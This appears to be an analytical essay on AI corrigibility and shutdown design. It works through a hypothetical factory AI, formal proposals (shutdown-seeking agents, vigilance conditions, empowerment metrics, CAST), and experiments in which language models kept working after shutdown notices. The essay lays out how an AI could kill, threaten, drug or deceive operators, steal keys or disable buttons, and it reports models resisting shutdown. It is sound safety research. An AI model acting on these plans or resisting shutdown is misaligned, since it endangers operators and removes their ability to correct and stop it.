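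Suppose the factory AI needs one such message a day, after it has altered the building but before it produces anything. The operators withhold permission with probability 0.1, and stopping is worth 0. The AI has two more plans. In plan F, it spends 2 units threatening the operators, who then always give permission. In plan G, it spends 2 units stealing the key and then carries out plan C. The table shows the scores for an AI that gets no compensation for being stopped, one that gets 90 per cent of Holtman's correction, and one that gets all of it.

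| Plan | No compensation | 90 per cent | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: leave everything intact | 90 | 99 | 100 |
| B: strip the wire | 0 | 90.09 | 100.1 |
| C: kill the operators | 0 | 90.09 | 100.1 |
| F: threaten the operators | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| G: steal the key, then kill the operators | 98.1 | 98.1 | 98.1 |

Without compensation, the AI would reject plan C because it leaves the operators dead and unable to send messages. The AI would also replace a flat battery in the transmitter, since production would stop if the transmitter failed. But it loses ten units on average to the operators' refusals, so it has a motive to threaten them or steal the key. Plan G scores highest because it gives the AI the key, so the AI no longer needs anyone to send messages.

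Full compensation removes that motive, but it also removes the operators' protection. The AI gains nothing by forcing the operators to give permission and loses nothing when they stop giving it. It therefore kills them to gain a tenth of a unit, receives no message, and stops. It produces nothing, but the correction credits it with 100.1 units.

The 90 per cent correction in the middle column is more promising. Holtman tried it as another way to discourage unstoppable sub-agents, and it worked, but it also created a weak incentive to lobby. In the factory, it makes plan A better than plan C by almost 9 units and reduces the motive to coerce the operators from 10 units to 1. Partial compensation can achieve both because the operators permit production on nine days out of ten. The AI would lose those nine days if they died, and would gain only the tenth by coercing them.

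This margin depends on good security. The AI threatens the operators if doing so loses it less than 1 unit, and steals the key if that loses it less than 1.1. Raising the compensation to 99.8 per cent shrinks the gain from coercion to 0.02 units and still leaves plan A 0.08 units ahead of plan C. But the AI would then gain from theft followed by killing if stealing the key lost it less than 0.12 units. The operators' knowledge also remains unprotected. If they would give permission just as often without their gauges, the AI gains by taking the gauges away. They could prevent this by refusing permission whenever they can't see what the factory is doing.

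### An AI that wants to be switched off

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down. People get it to do useful work by placing obstacles to shutdown and removing them once it has completed its tasks. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who can crack its codes. An AI that can't hack has to work for access, but if it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down instead of using the skill against people. Conitzer considers a variant in which the AI also has a secondary goal, such as a useful task, to pursue if it can't get itself shut down.

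Suppose the factory AI ranks plans by the chance of shutdown, highest first, and uses output only to break ties. Only the operators can press the button, and they press it with probability 0.1 under plan A but can't press it under plans B or C. The AI rejects B and C, even if one of them would yield 5,000 units. It would also replace the button's battery and keep the doorway clear. Unlike with a penalty, designers don't have to estimate what the AI might gain by breaking the button.

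This protects the operators only while they are the AI's best route to shutdown. An AI that could press the button itself wouldn't need them, but it would presumably press it at once and have little time to do damage.

The AI must also learn to want the right thing. Goldstein and Robinson suggest rewarding it in training for pressing a button, but admit that it might come to value pressing the button rather than shutting down. It would then have a reason to cut the button's wire, so that it could press the button and stay on. As a possible remedy, they suggest making all rewards negative, so that being off is better than anything else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which an agent values steps towards shutdown for their own sake and stays on to keep taking them. If the goal is simply to be off, the AI may find a destructive way to get there,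 such as blowing up the world, in Conitzer's example. Conitzer would instead make the goal to shut down by pressing the button.

### Provoking people into pressing

Soares and colleagues objected to rewarding shutdown because the AI would try to get people to press the button. The factory AI would release smoke over the nearest town if this raised the chance of a press from 0.1 to 0.99.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can make good work a surer route to shutdown than bad behaviour. Suppose the operators promise to switch the AI off once it has produced 100 units, and they keep that promise 95 per cent of the time. Smoke is still more effective, because it leads to shutdown 99 per cent of the time. Goldstein and Robinson therefore suggest responding to misbehaviour with a "slow shutdown", which cuts the AI's computing power until it is almost off and cannot speed up the shutdown.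 If the AI values a prompt shutdown at 1 and a slow one at 0.5, smoke has an expected value of 0.495 and honest work 0.95.

They also argue that mistakes will be safe. In their example, an AI meant to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures until people turn it off, and the designers then correct the next version. They say the objection would be decisive only if a critic showed that no suitable environment is possible.

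The reply works for disturbing pictures, because the harm is small and ends when the AI stops, but smoke may kill people before anyone reaches the button. The AI also has a reason to make its provocation as severe as necessary, and people who depend on the AI will put up with a lot before they switch it off.

A slow shutdown is also a problem because the button exists largely for emergencies, when people want the AI to stop at once. If they always stop it slowly, it keeps some computing power while the emergency continues, but if they make an exception for real emergencies, it has a reason to cause one. Thorstad doesn't assume that it is bad for an AI to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe, and a truthful warning would be welcome. But a shutdown-seeking AI gains just as much by raising a false alarm or causing the catastrophe itself.

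Conitzer has a better answer to manipulation, which is to give the AI an easier way to reach the button. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, or barriers that limit what it can reach. The inner one is deliberately weak, the outer one is as strong as possible, and the button is between them. Any dangerous ability should be enough to open the inner sandbox. For instance, it could open when the AI solves a set of puzzles about what people are thinking, provided that these are easier than manipulating a real person. The AI would then reach the button before it could manipulate anyone into pressing it.

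Conitzer lists the assumptions needed to prove that this works, and considers them strong. Designers must anticipate every dangerous ability, and the AI's abilities must not jump past the level that opens the inner sandbox. The AI must go straight to the button when it can, and people must then stop building stronger AIs. The smoke example also shows a gap, because an AI that already runs a factory can cause an emergency without any new ability.

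An AI that expects only one chance to shut down might also disempower people first so that they couldn't interfere. Goldstein and Robinson answer that trying to shut down directly would be more reliable, and that people who noticed the plan could simply let the AI shut down. But a direct attempt is reliable only if the button is easy to reach, and their design gets work out of the AI by making it hard to reach. They acknowledge that the AI may also resist having its shutdown goal removed.

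If the button is too easy to reach, the AI does no work. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls a shutdown-seeking agent fairly safe but not very useful. Goldstein and Robinson suggest using such agents to test a development process and then giving later AIs other goals, but those later AIs would no longer switch themselves off if they became dangerous.

### Fail-safe machines and agents that plan

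Many machines stop when a signal disappears. A train's air brakes come on if the brake pipe loses pressure, and a lift's brake engages if it loses electric current. The permission messages apply the same principle to an AI.

The principle works well against accidents. With an ordinary button, a broken wire or a flat battery leaves the AI running and may go unnoticed until someone needs to stop it. If the AI stops whenever it receives no signal, the same fault stops it. Even the fully compensated AI in the factory, which has no reason to protect the wire, stops after stripping it. It also stops after killing the operators, which prevents further harm but not their deaths.

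Holtman points out that engineers can give a limited AI, such as a self-driving car, an off-switch that none of its moving parts can damage or block. They can't do this for an AI that builds new machines and controls them over the internet. If such an AI benefits from permission messages, it has a reason to find the easiest way of getting them, whereas a train doesn't look for another source of air pressure when its brake pipe leaks. A valid signature on a message proves only that the sender had the key.

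Fail-safe design also assumes that stopping is safe. A stationary train is usually safer than a runaway one, but an AI may have become indispensable. Conitzer worries about this with an AI that works well for years and then finds a way to switch itself off. If an indispensable AI needed permission messages to keep running, its operators would have to keep sending them even if they wanted it to stop.

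## What it means for the human operators to be intact

An AI can keep its shutdown button working and its operators alive and still leave them unable to stop it. A commenter raised this problem with the design in which two subagents each hold a veto. Both subagents stake all their influence on the state of the button, so they need to read it accurately, and people near the button could cause errors by cutting a wire or blocking a camera's view. The commenter expected the AI to move the button into a high-security vault surrounded by sensors, with no people nearby.

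In the factory, suppose cleaners and visitors accidentally break the button's circuit one day in a hundred. A proper stop is worth 50 to the shutdown subagent, so the subagent loses half a unit on average if the button stays within people's reach. Locking the button in a vault prevents that loss. The operators can then no longer reach the button, but this doesn't matter to the subagent because it plans as if the button will be pressed without them.

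The vault is one of many ways to do this. The table lists six things the factory AI might do to gain a tenth of a unit, all of which leave the operators alive.

| What the AI does | Would an attempt to press succeed? | Would the operators try to press when production does harm? |
|---|---|---|
| puts the button in a vault | no | yes |
| confines the operators to a dormitory | no | yes |
| feeds false readings to their gauges | yes | no |
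| gives them a drug that keeps them content | yes | no |
| replaces them with people who approve everything | yes | no |
| makes the town depend on the factory's heat | yes | not if stopping would do more harm |

An AI that only has to keep its operators alive could do any of these. *Stop button* has the AI make sure that any attempt to press the button would succeed, which rules out the vault and the dormitory. Ruling out the other four requires a condition on people's judgement and on how stopping the AI would affect them.

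### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt set out such conditions in a causal model. The AI makes a decision, the human requests shutdown or doesn't, and the AI makes another decision. The outcome determines whether the AI and its subagents stop, and how well off the human is. Unlike Soares and colleagues' model, this one includes the human's utility, $U$, where 0 is neutral. It also allows for humans who behave irrationally.

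An AI is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

1. **Obedience.** The AI and its subagents would certainly stop if the human asked.
2. **Vigilance.** The human is certain to ask whenever continuing has a lower expected utility than stopping, given what the human can observe.
3. **Caution.** Stopping the AI leaves the human with an expected utility of at least 0.

Caution covers the last row of the table. Suppose production is doing 10 units of harm, but the town relies on the factory's heat, and stopping production would do 20 units of harm. A vigilant operator leaves the factory running, so the AI has no order to disobey, but people are still 10 units worse off than neutral.

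Any AI that meets all three conditions leaves the human with an expected utility of at least 0. To see why, take anything the human might observe. If continuing then looks worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient AI stops, so the human gets the value of stopping. Otherwise the human already expects at least that much. Averaging over everything the human might observe gives

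$$E[U]\;\ge\;E[U_{S=0}]\;\ge\;0$$

where $U_{S=0}$ is the human's utility if the AI stops. The second inequality is caution. Nayebi's guarantee of benefit takes vigilance for granted, whereas here the AI has to ensure it.

The guarantee is limited because vigilance depends on what people can observe. As before, let a day's production be worth +10 to people with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Operators with working gauges get 6 on average, because they can stop production on bad days. If the AI removes the gauges, production has an expected value of 2, so the operators have no reason to stop it and still count as vigilant, even though they now get 2 instead of 6.

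If only 40 per cent of days are good, the expected value without gauges is −2, so vigilant operators would press the button every morning. An AI that wants output would therefore keep the gauges when people distrust it by default and remove them when people let it run by default. Carey and Everitt note that better-informed people can be vigilant while requesting shutdown less often, but their conditions don't require the AI to inform anyone.

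Operators can also meet the vigilance condition while believing false readings. Under the definition, the expected utility of continuing is calculated from the AI's actual behaviour, so a gauge stuck on "good" is no evidence that production is good. Operators who believe the gauge and keep the factory running fail the condition if 40 per cent of days are good, but meet it if 60 per cent are.

The conditions also allow other kinds of influence. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an AI cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human needn't stop it, because the cure outweighs the manipulation. An AI might even manipulate people into being vigilant.

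Replacing the operators raises a different difficulty, because shutdown instructability holds only relative to a particular human. If the new operators really do like everything the factory makes, they are vigilant by their own standards. Designers therefore have to specify that $U$ belongs to the previous operators or to the public.

Carey and Everitt suggest treating the conditions as constraints, so that the AI maximises its ordinary reward only among policies that satisfy all three. Designers then don't need to choose a penalty, and the AI would reject any plan that broke a condition, even one that yielded 5,000 units.

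However, the operators must be vigilant with probability one. If an operator dozes off one day in 10,000, every plan may be ruled out. Lowering the requirement to 99 per cent makes plans available again, but it also lets the AI reduce vigilance to that level. The AI would lower the chance of vigilance from 99.99 to 99 per cent even if doing so gained it only a tenth of a unit.

### When people change their minds

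An AI could also stop at the right times without listening to anybody. Carey and Everitt call an AI "shutdown aligned" if it stops whenever continuing looks worse for the human, whether or not the human asks. If the AI is also cautious, the same guarantee of benefit holds, by the same argument without the step about requests. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and does the opposite of what the user tells it.

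The factory AI would be shutdown aligned if it locked its operators in the dormitory, read the gauges itself and stopped on every bad day. People would get the full 6 on average. But suppose they come to care more about clean air, and the days that used to be worth +10 are now worth −10 to them. They want the factory stopped every day, but the AI still follows their old preferences and runs it 60 per cent of the time. They now get −6 on average and can't do anything about it.

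Alexander Turner had proposed a test for this, called non-obstruction. Suppose people's values change, and their behaviour changes accordingly. An AI passes the test for that change if people still do at least as well as they would by shutting it down. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI passes for every change that preserves vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. The test doesn't require caution, so an AI that has made itself indispensable can pass.

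The proof shows why the conditions must hold with certainty. If there is any situation, however unlikely, in which the AI would disobey a shutdown request or the human would fail to make one, then under some possible set of values, a failure there would be so bad that people would have done better to shut the AI down. A small chance of failure is acceptable only if people never come to hold such values.

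### What utility indifference takes for granted

Proposition 16 in Carey and Everitt is the earlier result that utility indifference is safe if the best plan for the task already leaves the human vigilant and the AI able to obey. In the proof, the assumptions supply both vigilance and caution, and the design adds only a penalty large enough to make the AI stop when somebody asks and stopping is possible.

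Even then, the proposition guarantees only a weaker form of obedience, which covers requests that have some chance of occurring. Suppose the operators have decided never to stop the factory on Sundays, and the AI disconnects the button every Sunday. It disobeys no order, so it satisfies the weaker condition. If the operators later change their minds and press the button on a Sunday, the factory won't stop.

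The earlier counterexample, in which an obedient AI gains γ by manipulating its operator, isolates the assumption about vigilance. Under causal indifference, the AI's score for manipulating is γ + 1 + β, where β is the part it earns by stopping on request. It earns β even if the operator would no longer ask it to stop when necessary, so nothing in the score offsets γ.

### Rewarding people's power

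The definition of vigilance depends on what people actually want. Another line of work has the AI protect or increase people's ability to get whatever they might want, so the AI doesn't need to know what they want.

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined "empowerment" as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the later state of the world, meaning the most information the actions can carry about what happens. Someone with eight actions that lead to eight different outcomes has three bits of empowerment, while someone in a locked cell has very little. Christoph Salge and Polani suggested empowerment in 2017 as a replacement for the three laws of robotics. Empowerment is hard to compute, so later researchers trained assistants on approximations of it.

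Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace channel capacity with a measure based on goals. For each person $h$ and each goal $g$ that the person might have, the AI estimates $V_h(g)$, the probability that the person would achieve it. The estimate allows for the person's mistakes, other people's behaviour and the AI's own policy. The person's power, in bits, is

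$$W_h=\log_2 X_h,\qquad X_h=\sum_g V_h(g)^{\zeta}$$

When $\zeta$ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has $X$ = 2, or one bit. If they can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, $X$ = 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or zero bits. The measure therefore gives more weight to outcomes that people can rely on.

At each moment, the AI's reward combines everybody's power:

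$$U_r=-\Big(\sum_h X_h^{-\xi}\Big)^{\eta}$$

It then adds up these rewards over time, with later ones counting for less. The parameter $\xi$ controls how strongly the AI favours people with little power, and $\eta$ discourages it from trading power at one time for power at another. Heitzig and Potham set $\xi$ to 1, so taking away one person's last choice between two options raises the sum over people by 0.5, which lowers the reward. No gain to one other person who already has two options can make up for that.

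This covers several rows of the table without listing them. Confined operators can achieve fewer goals, and drugging them makes them less likely to achieve the rest. False gauges usually lead people to make bad choices. In each case the AI loses reward, whatever the operators want.

However, the AI can sometimes raise its reward by deceiving people. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, two people can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each reaches their goal with probability 3/4. If only one cooperates, that person succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other is certain to succeed. When both know what the other will do, one cooperates and the other defects, and the AI's reward is −10 with $\eta$ at 1. If the AI makes each believe that the other will defect, both cooperate and its reward rises to about −3.6. Such an AI might tell each of two operators that the other has stopped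 watching the gauges, so that both keep watching.

Another gap concerns the replacement of operators. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version of the objective from axioms. One axiom, anonymity, makes the total depend only on how much power people have, not on who has it. If an alert operator and a compliant one swap jobs and amounts of power, the total stays the same.

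### Ten operators in a town of a million

To test the 2025 objective on the factory case, suppose the factory serves a million people, including ten operators, and everyone has $X$ = 100. In Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person in a permanent coma has $X$ = 1. We can count death the same way, because their set of goals is wide enough that some goal comes true whatever happens. Suppose also that the extra output from a damaging plan permanently raises everyone else's $X$ to 100.1.

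With $\xi$ at 1, the AI minimizes the sum of $1/X$. Plan A, which leaves everything intact, gives a sum of 10,000. Plan C, which kills the operators, gives 9,999.91, so it scores slightly better. The formula prevents a gain to any one person from outweighing the loss of an operator, but tiny gains to a million people can still outweigh it.

With $\xi$ at 2, plan A gives 100 and plan C about 109.8, so the AI prefers to spare the operators. It still prefers to strip the wire, which gives about 99.8, because the button is only one of the operators' hundred or so options. The 2026 paper gives a general rule for protecting someone's last choice between two options. If $k$ other people each have one such choice too, no gain to them can make up for the loss as long as $k\le 2^{\xi}-1$. Protecting the choice against gains to a million other people requires a $\xi$ of about 20.

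The AI also doesn't always take the action with the highest value. Heitzig and Potham have it choose each action with a probability proportional to $(-Q)^{-\beta}$, where $Q$ is the action's long-run value, because the measure may miss something important about power and an AI that maximised it could do great damage. But in the factory with $\xi$ at 2, and with $\eta$ = 1.1 and $\beta$ = 5 as in their experiment, an AI choosing among plans A, B and C would pick plan C about 23 per cent of the time. A larger $\beta$ would make this rarer, but would also make the AI rely more on the measure being right.

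### The off-switch as one more option

Heitzig and Potham work out what their AI would do if it had a pause button, whose effect people can undo, and a destroy button, whose effect is permanent. A person's $X$ is 100 with the AI's help and some lower number $x$ without it. Each button that the AI leaves enabled adds 1 to $X$, since it gives the person one more thing they can bring about.

Suppose the AI expects the person to press each button with probability 0.01 whenever possible, and discounts each step by a factor of 0.99. For almost any $x$, it enables the pause button and disables the destroy button, but if $x$ is below about 1, it disables both. It enables both only if the person is much less likely to destroy it. If that probability is 0.001, $x$ has to be at least 92. The 2026 paper reaches a similar result for its revised objective.

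When $x$ = 50, having the destroy button as an extra option adds about 0.0001 per step, while losing the AI's help subtracts 0.01 from every later step. This calculation assumes the AI's helpfulness is known, but people want a shutdown button mainly because the AI may be doing harm without knowing it. An AI that wrongly believed that people would be nearly helpless without it would disable both buttons.

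The objective can also reward human dependence on the AI. $V_h(g)$ takes the AI's behaviour into account, so operators locked in a dormitory have plenty of power by this measure if the AI reliably does whatever they ask. Their $X$ is high with the AI's help and low without it. This is also the situation in which the AI has most reason to disable the pause button. Carey and Everitt's caution condition rules this out. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it may later start acting at random or minimising human power. That would give it a reason to leave people able to manage without it, and perhaps to leave them the destroy button.

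The experiment in the 2025 paper is a proof of concept. A simulated person wants to reach a square behind a locked door. The robot doesn't know this and is rewarded only for the person's power, with every open square treated as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. This is good evidence that the objective can make a robot helpful without it guessing what the person wants. However, the robot had no off-switch and nothing to gain from harming the person.

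### Whose power, and on whose estimate

An assistant that increases one person's power may reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team has nowhere to work together. The paper counts a bystander as disempowered if the assistant leaves them with less empowerment than a reference assistant would. It introduces Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds, to measure this.

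Heitzig and Potham count everybody to avoid favouring one user, but a small group of operators then carries little weight. Clark found the same problem with objectives based on welfare. Giving the operators extra weight would protect them better, but the AI would then take power from bystanders for the operators' benefit.

The approach also depends on how accurately the AI models people. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could lead to "wishful thinking", in which the AI adopts convenient but inaccurate models, particularly of how people behave. If it models operators as deciding just as well under sedation, it will calculate no loss from sedating them. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach, and they expect disputes over who counts as human.

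People may also want to give up power. In another of their examples, the AI can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. With $X$ at 100 and a discount factor of 0.99, it provides the pill only if the chance of the person taking it at any step is below about one in a million. Most people would approve of that. But the same reasoning gives the AI a reason to make it difficult for an operator to retire and hand over control, if retirement leaves the operator with fewer options, even when the operator has thought the decision through.

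### Narrow and broad definitions

"Alive and able to press the button" is easy to check, but operators can meet this definition while reading false gauges or while drugged and contented. Designers can add clauses about gauges and drugs, which returns them to listing forbidden acts. Vigilance covers all these cases, except where missing information leaves people willing to let the AI run. But testing for vigilance requires the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt point out that designers who had that function could have the AI maximise it, and would have much less need of a shutdown button.

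Measuring power requires less knowledge of human values, but it still requires some. Somebody has to decide which goals count, how to model people's mistakes, and what value to give $\xi$. In the town of a million, the choice between $\xi = 1$ and $\xi = 2$ determines whether the AI prefers the operators dead.

Carey and Everitt hope that methods which don't require full knowledge of human values can come close enough to vigilance. For example, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the operators, and researchers could use tools to inspect an AI's internals and detect lying. Carey and Everitt expect that some of these methods won't provide certainty.

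A factory could also hold drills, in which the gauges show a disaster and a supervisor records whether anyone presses the button. A drill only requires people to agree that this particular disaster is bad. But an AI whose operators must pass the drills has no reason to keep them alert to anything except the disasters they rehearse.

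## Training language models to protect human control, and tests of whether they do

Most people can tell that drugging an AI's operators or feeding them false readings takes away their control, even though nobody has written a formula that covers every case. A language model may be able to tell too, because it learns from vast amounts of human writing. Developers could then train an AI to protect human control without first defining it.

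### Acting on what the overseer wants

Paul Christiano argued for this approach in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, which has the same title as the paper by Soares and colleagues. He wanted an AI that helps its overseer correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and keep effective control of resources. To achieve this, the AI would act on the overseer's short-term preferences. Overseers want the AI to stop when they press the off-button, so it would stop. It wouldn't have to be compensated for stopping or treat the press as evidence about some deeper goal.

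In one version, the AI takes the action it predicts the overseer would be happiest with. In the factory, the operators would strongly object to plan C, even for another 0.1 units of output, because the exhaust would kill them. They would also want to know about a flat battery in the shutdown button, so the AI would report it or replace it, even though nobody had put batteries on a list.

This doesn't require the AI's predictions to be very accurate. Christiano argues that if an AI is considering an action because it would mislead the overseer, it should have little trouble predicting that the overseer would object. This argument is strongest for deliberate interference. When the damage would be incidental, the AI is considering the action for some other reason, such as a shorter vent, so it has to look for effects on human control that play no part in its plan.

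The protection is also only as strong as the overseer's wish to stay in control. Operators who are tired of watching gauges may want the gauges removed, which would give an AI that acts on their short-term preferences a reason to remove them.

Christiano expects small errors to shrink over time. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of what the overseer wants can still tell that the overseer would want that idea corrected, so it helps with the correction. It also builds successors that serve the overseer's actual preferences instead of its own mistaken version of them. Christiano calls this a broad "basin of attraction". By contrast, an AI that accepts correction only because it shares people's long-term goals could turn against them over a slight difference in those goals.

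Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Soares's co-authors, doubted that such behaviour would last. He argued that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the same principle once it is more intelligent. Christiano replied that training would shape the way the AI reasons, so corrigibility wouldn't be a separate principle for it to reconsider. But he conceded that a learned behaviour can fail in situations unlike those in training, and that learned corrigibility isn't adequate protection against this.

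### A learned concept of human control

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes (2021) proposes keeping the AI's ordinary task and adding a learned concept of humans remaining in control. The AI judges how well each plan fits "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", then picks a plan that does well on both.

The second concept covers the whole course of a plan. If the AI only cared that people ended up in control, it could take control away from them now and give it back much later. Similarly, if it were rewarded only for the button working at the end of the day, it could disconnect the button in the morning and reconnect it in the evening.

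Byrnes counts fixing a broken off-switch as part of corrigibility, so a plan that left the switch broken would presumably fit the concept poorly and score badly. The AI would also avoid deliberately rewriting itself or building an uncontrollable successor, because those plans would score badly too. Byrnes admits that the AI could still do either by accident.

Combining the two judgements means choosing how much each one counts. Suppose the factory AI rates a plan's fit with human control from 0 to 1, and a full point counts as much as 50 units of output. Plan A, which leaves everything intact, has a fit of 0.98 and scores 149. Plan C has a fit of 0.01 and scores 100.6, so the AI rejects it. But removing one gauge out of many might lower the fit only from 0.98 to 0.979, which subtracts 0.05 from the score. The AI would therefore remove the gauge to gain 0.1 units of output, and could then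 repeat the calculation for the next gauge.

A capable AI also compares many plans, which magnifies any error in the concepts it has learned. If a concept wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, an AI that considers a million harmful plans will find about a hundred that look safe. Byrnes suggests that the AI could notice when a plan leads to a situation where its concepts are no longer reliable, then rate the plan lower or ask a person. Byrnes considers how to make this work an important, hard and open question.

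A commenter found the proposal far too abstract and asked for a formula for "the humans remain in control" in a toy environment, guessing that it might look like a measure of human empowerment. A formula would make the proposal much easier to check, but someone would again have to choose whose power counts and how much, which a learned concept was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

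In Byrnes's design, human control competes with the goal of making paperclips. Max Harms's *0. CAST* (2024) removes this competition by making corrigibility the AI's only goal (CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target"). The AI treats itself as a tool that may be flawed, and tries to keep its "principal", the person it serves, able to correct it. It does useful work when the principal tells it to, because a person whose instructions had no effect couldn't correct much.

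For an AI like this in the factory, an extra 0.1 units matters only because the operators asked for it. Designers therefore don't need to set a penalty larger than anything the AI could gain by doing damage.

Harms illustrates the idea with stories about an AI called Cora and its principal, Prince. In one, Cora finds a rusty nail sticking out of a garage wall. Prince couldn't correct Cora if he were seriously ill or dead, so Cora removes the nail, tells him, and keeps it in case he wants it back. If Prince died, Cora would leave a note explaining that it no longer had a principal, then go dormant. Most of the formal designs lack this incentive to protect the person who can correct the AI.

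It is harder to control how much an AI does to keep itself correctable. In another story, Cora follows Prince around the house to keep his attention, because an inattentive principal can't correct it, and stops only when he orders it to. Harms accepts that an AI with this goal can always find another way to use spare time or energy to make itself easier to correct. The operators would have to tell the factory AI how much inspection was enough.

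Harms disagrees with Christiano about how to make an AI corrigible. Harms argues that training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences won't automatically make it corrigible, so developers should aim for corrigibility directly. Mixing corrigibility with other goals is risky because those goals can give the AI reasons to resist correction. Clark argues that even a goal of human welfare gives little protection to people's power to override the AI.

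Harms acknowledges that an AI that only wants to be correctable will serve a bad principal as readily as a good one, which is a serious drawback. Harms would prefer the world to stop developing more capable AI for now, and offers CAST as the best target for people who go ahead anyway.

### A formula that rewarded ruin

Harms also proposed a mathematical measure of a principal's power, and later added a warning that it had "failed catastrophically". The measure compares two imagined cases in which a person has the same real wishes but makes different requests. It evaluates both cases by the wishes expressed in the first request.

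Suppose someone who really wants a blue house asks for red in the first case and for blue in the second. To someone who wanted red, a red house would be worth 10, a blue one 0 and a destroyed one −1,000. The AI's score is the value of the first outcome minus the value of the second, using these numbers. An obedient AI paints the house the requested colour each time and scores 10 − 0 = 10. An AI that can tell what people really want could score 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010 by obeying requests that don't match the person's real wishes and destroying the house when they do match. People usually ask for what they want, so this AI would usually destroy their houses.

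Harms noticed the flaw more than a year after publishing the formula. The mistake doesn't refute the informal idea, and Harms still thinks corrigibility is a better target than human values as a whole. But it is a reason to be wary of measures of human power in general, because this one looked reasonable yet rewarded the AI for making people's real choices disastrous.

Harms has also become more doubtful about the basin of attraction. An AI may behave almost corrigibly and yet have a design that no small change can make fully corrigible. Developers would then have to replace the design, and the replacement might have new flaws. Developers can also use tests to find and correct some faults, but not those that would appear only after release. Harms now thinks they would need a much better theory of how minds work to know what to look for.

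Jeremy Gillen, who debated Harms in Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), doubts that an early attempt at CAST would make a superintelligent AI behave any better. Harms told Robert Wiblin in an October 2025 interview that essentially no empirical work had tested CAST.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers have combined oversight with other goals, which Harms advises against. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the models to be helpful and ethical, but to give a very high priority to not undermining human oversight, including people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down their AI systems.

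Most of this guidance concerns what Claude should refrain from doing, but Anthropic also asks it to be open about safety-relevant aspects of a situation and to report rogue behaviour by itself or other AIs without being asked. A model that followed this guidance would probably tell the operators about a flat battery. The absolute prohibitions, including one on seriously undermining Anthropic's oversight of AI, limit what Claude may do and don't set goals for it to promote. They could rule out stripping the wire, but they wouldn't require a repair.

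In 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its models to adopt self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of their own, but the factory AI has neither goal when it strips the wire for copper. OpenAI also asks models to control the side effects of their work and tell people about them. This instruction fits the factory case better, provided the model recognises a broken shutdown button as a side effect worth mentioning.

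### Models that kept working after a shutdown notice

Published rules don't show how models behave. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad, who calls this the most comprehensive assessment of its kind, reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

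An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the researchers added that Grok 4 should comply even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted 67 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 2 per cent when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Thorstad gives several reasons not to conclude that future AIs will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. Nothing harmful was at stake, this was one study of one task, and a single model accounted for most of the resistance. The last point is fair for the runs in which the researchers asked the models to comply. Without that request, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

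Thorstad's remaining objection is that clearer instructions might have removed the behaviour altogether. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examined this in a similar environment, based on earlier work by Palisade Research, which ran the maths experiment. The team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition.

| What the team told the model | Immediate compliance |
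|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| It may receive a shutdown notice and must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over every other instruction, with the way to comply spelled out | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down, but only after it had finished the task | 100% |

These figures aren't comparable with the rates for o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, because Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, while Palisade counted only successful resistance. With the clearer instructions, o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs.

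The team concluded that the models were unsure which of two instructions mattered more, and that the experiment provides little evidence of a drive to survive. Gemini's reasoning often supports this reading. In 89 per cent of the runs in which it failed to comply despite a warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle.

Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its wording would work everywhere. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well, even in DeepMind's environment, so small differences in phrasing matter. A model that never fails in 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3 per cent.

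### Whether the explanation matters

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post thought ambiguity was the wrong explanation. On this view, the models had worked out that shutdown would stop them from finishing, and explicit instructions merely outweighed that reasoning. Developers can forbid the harmful shortcuts they think of, but no prompt can cover every shortcut. The commenter also expected this kind of reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

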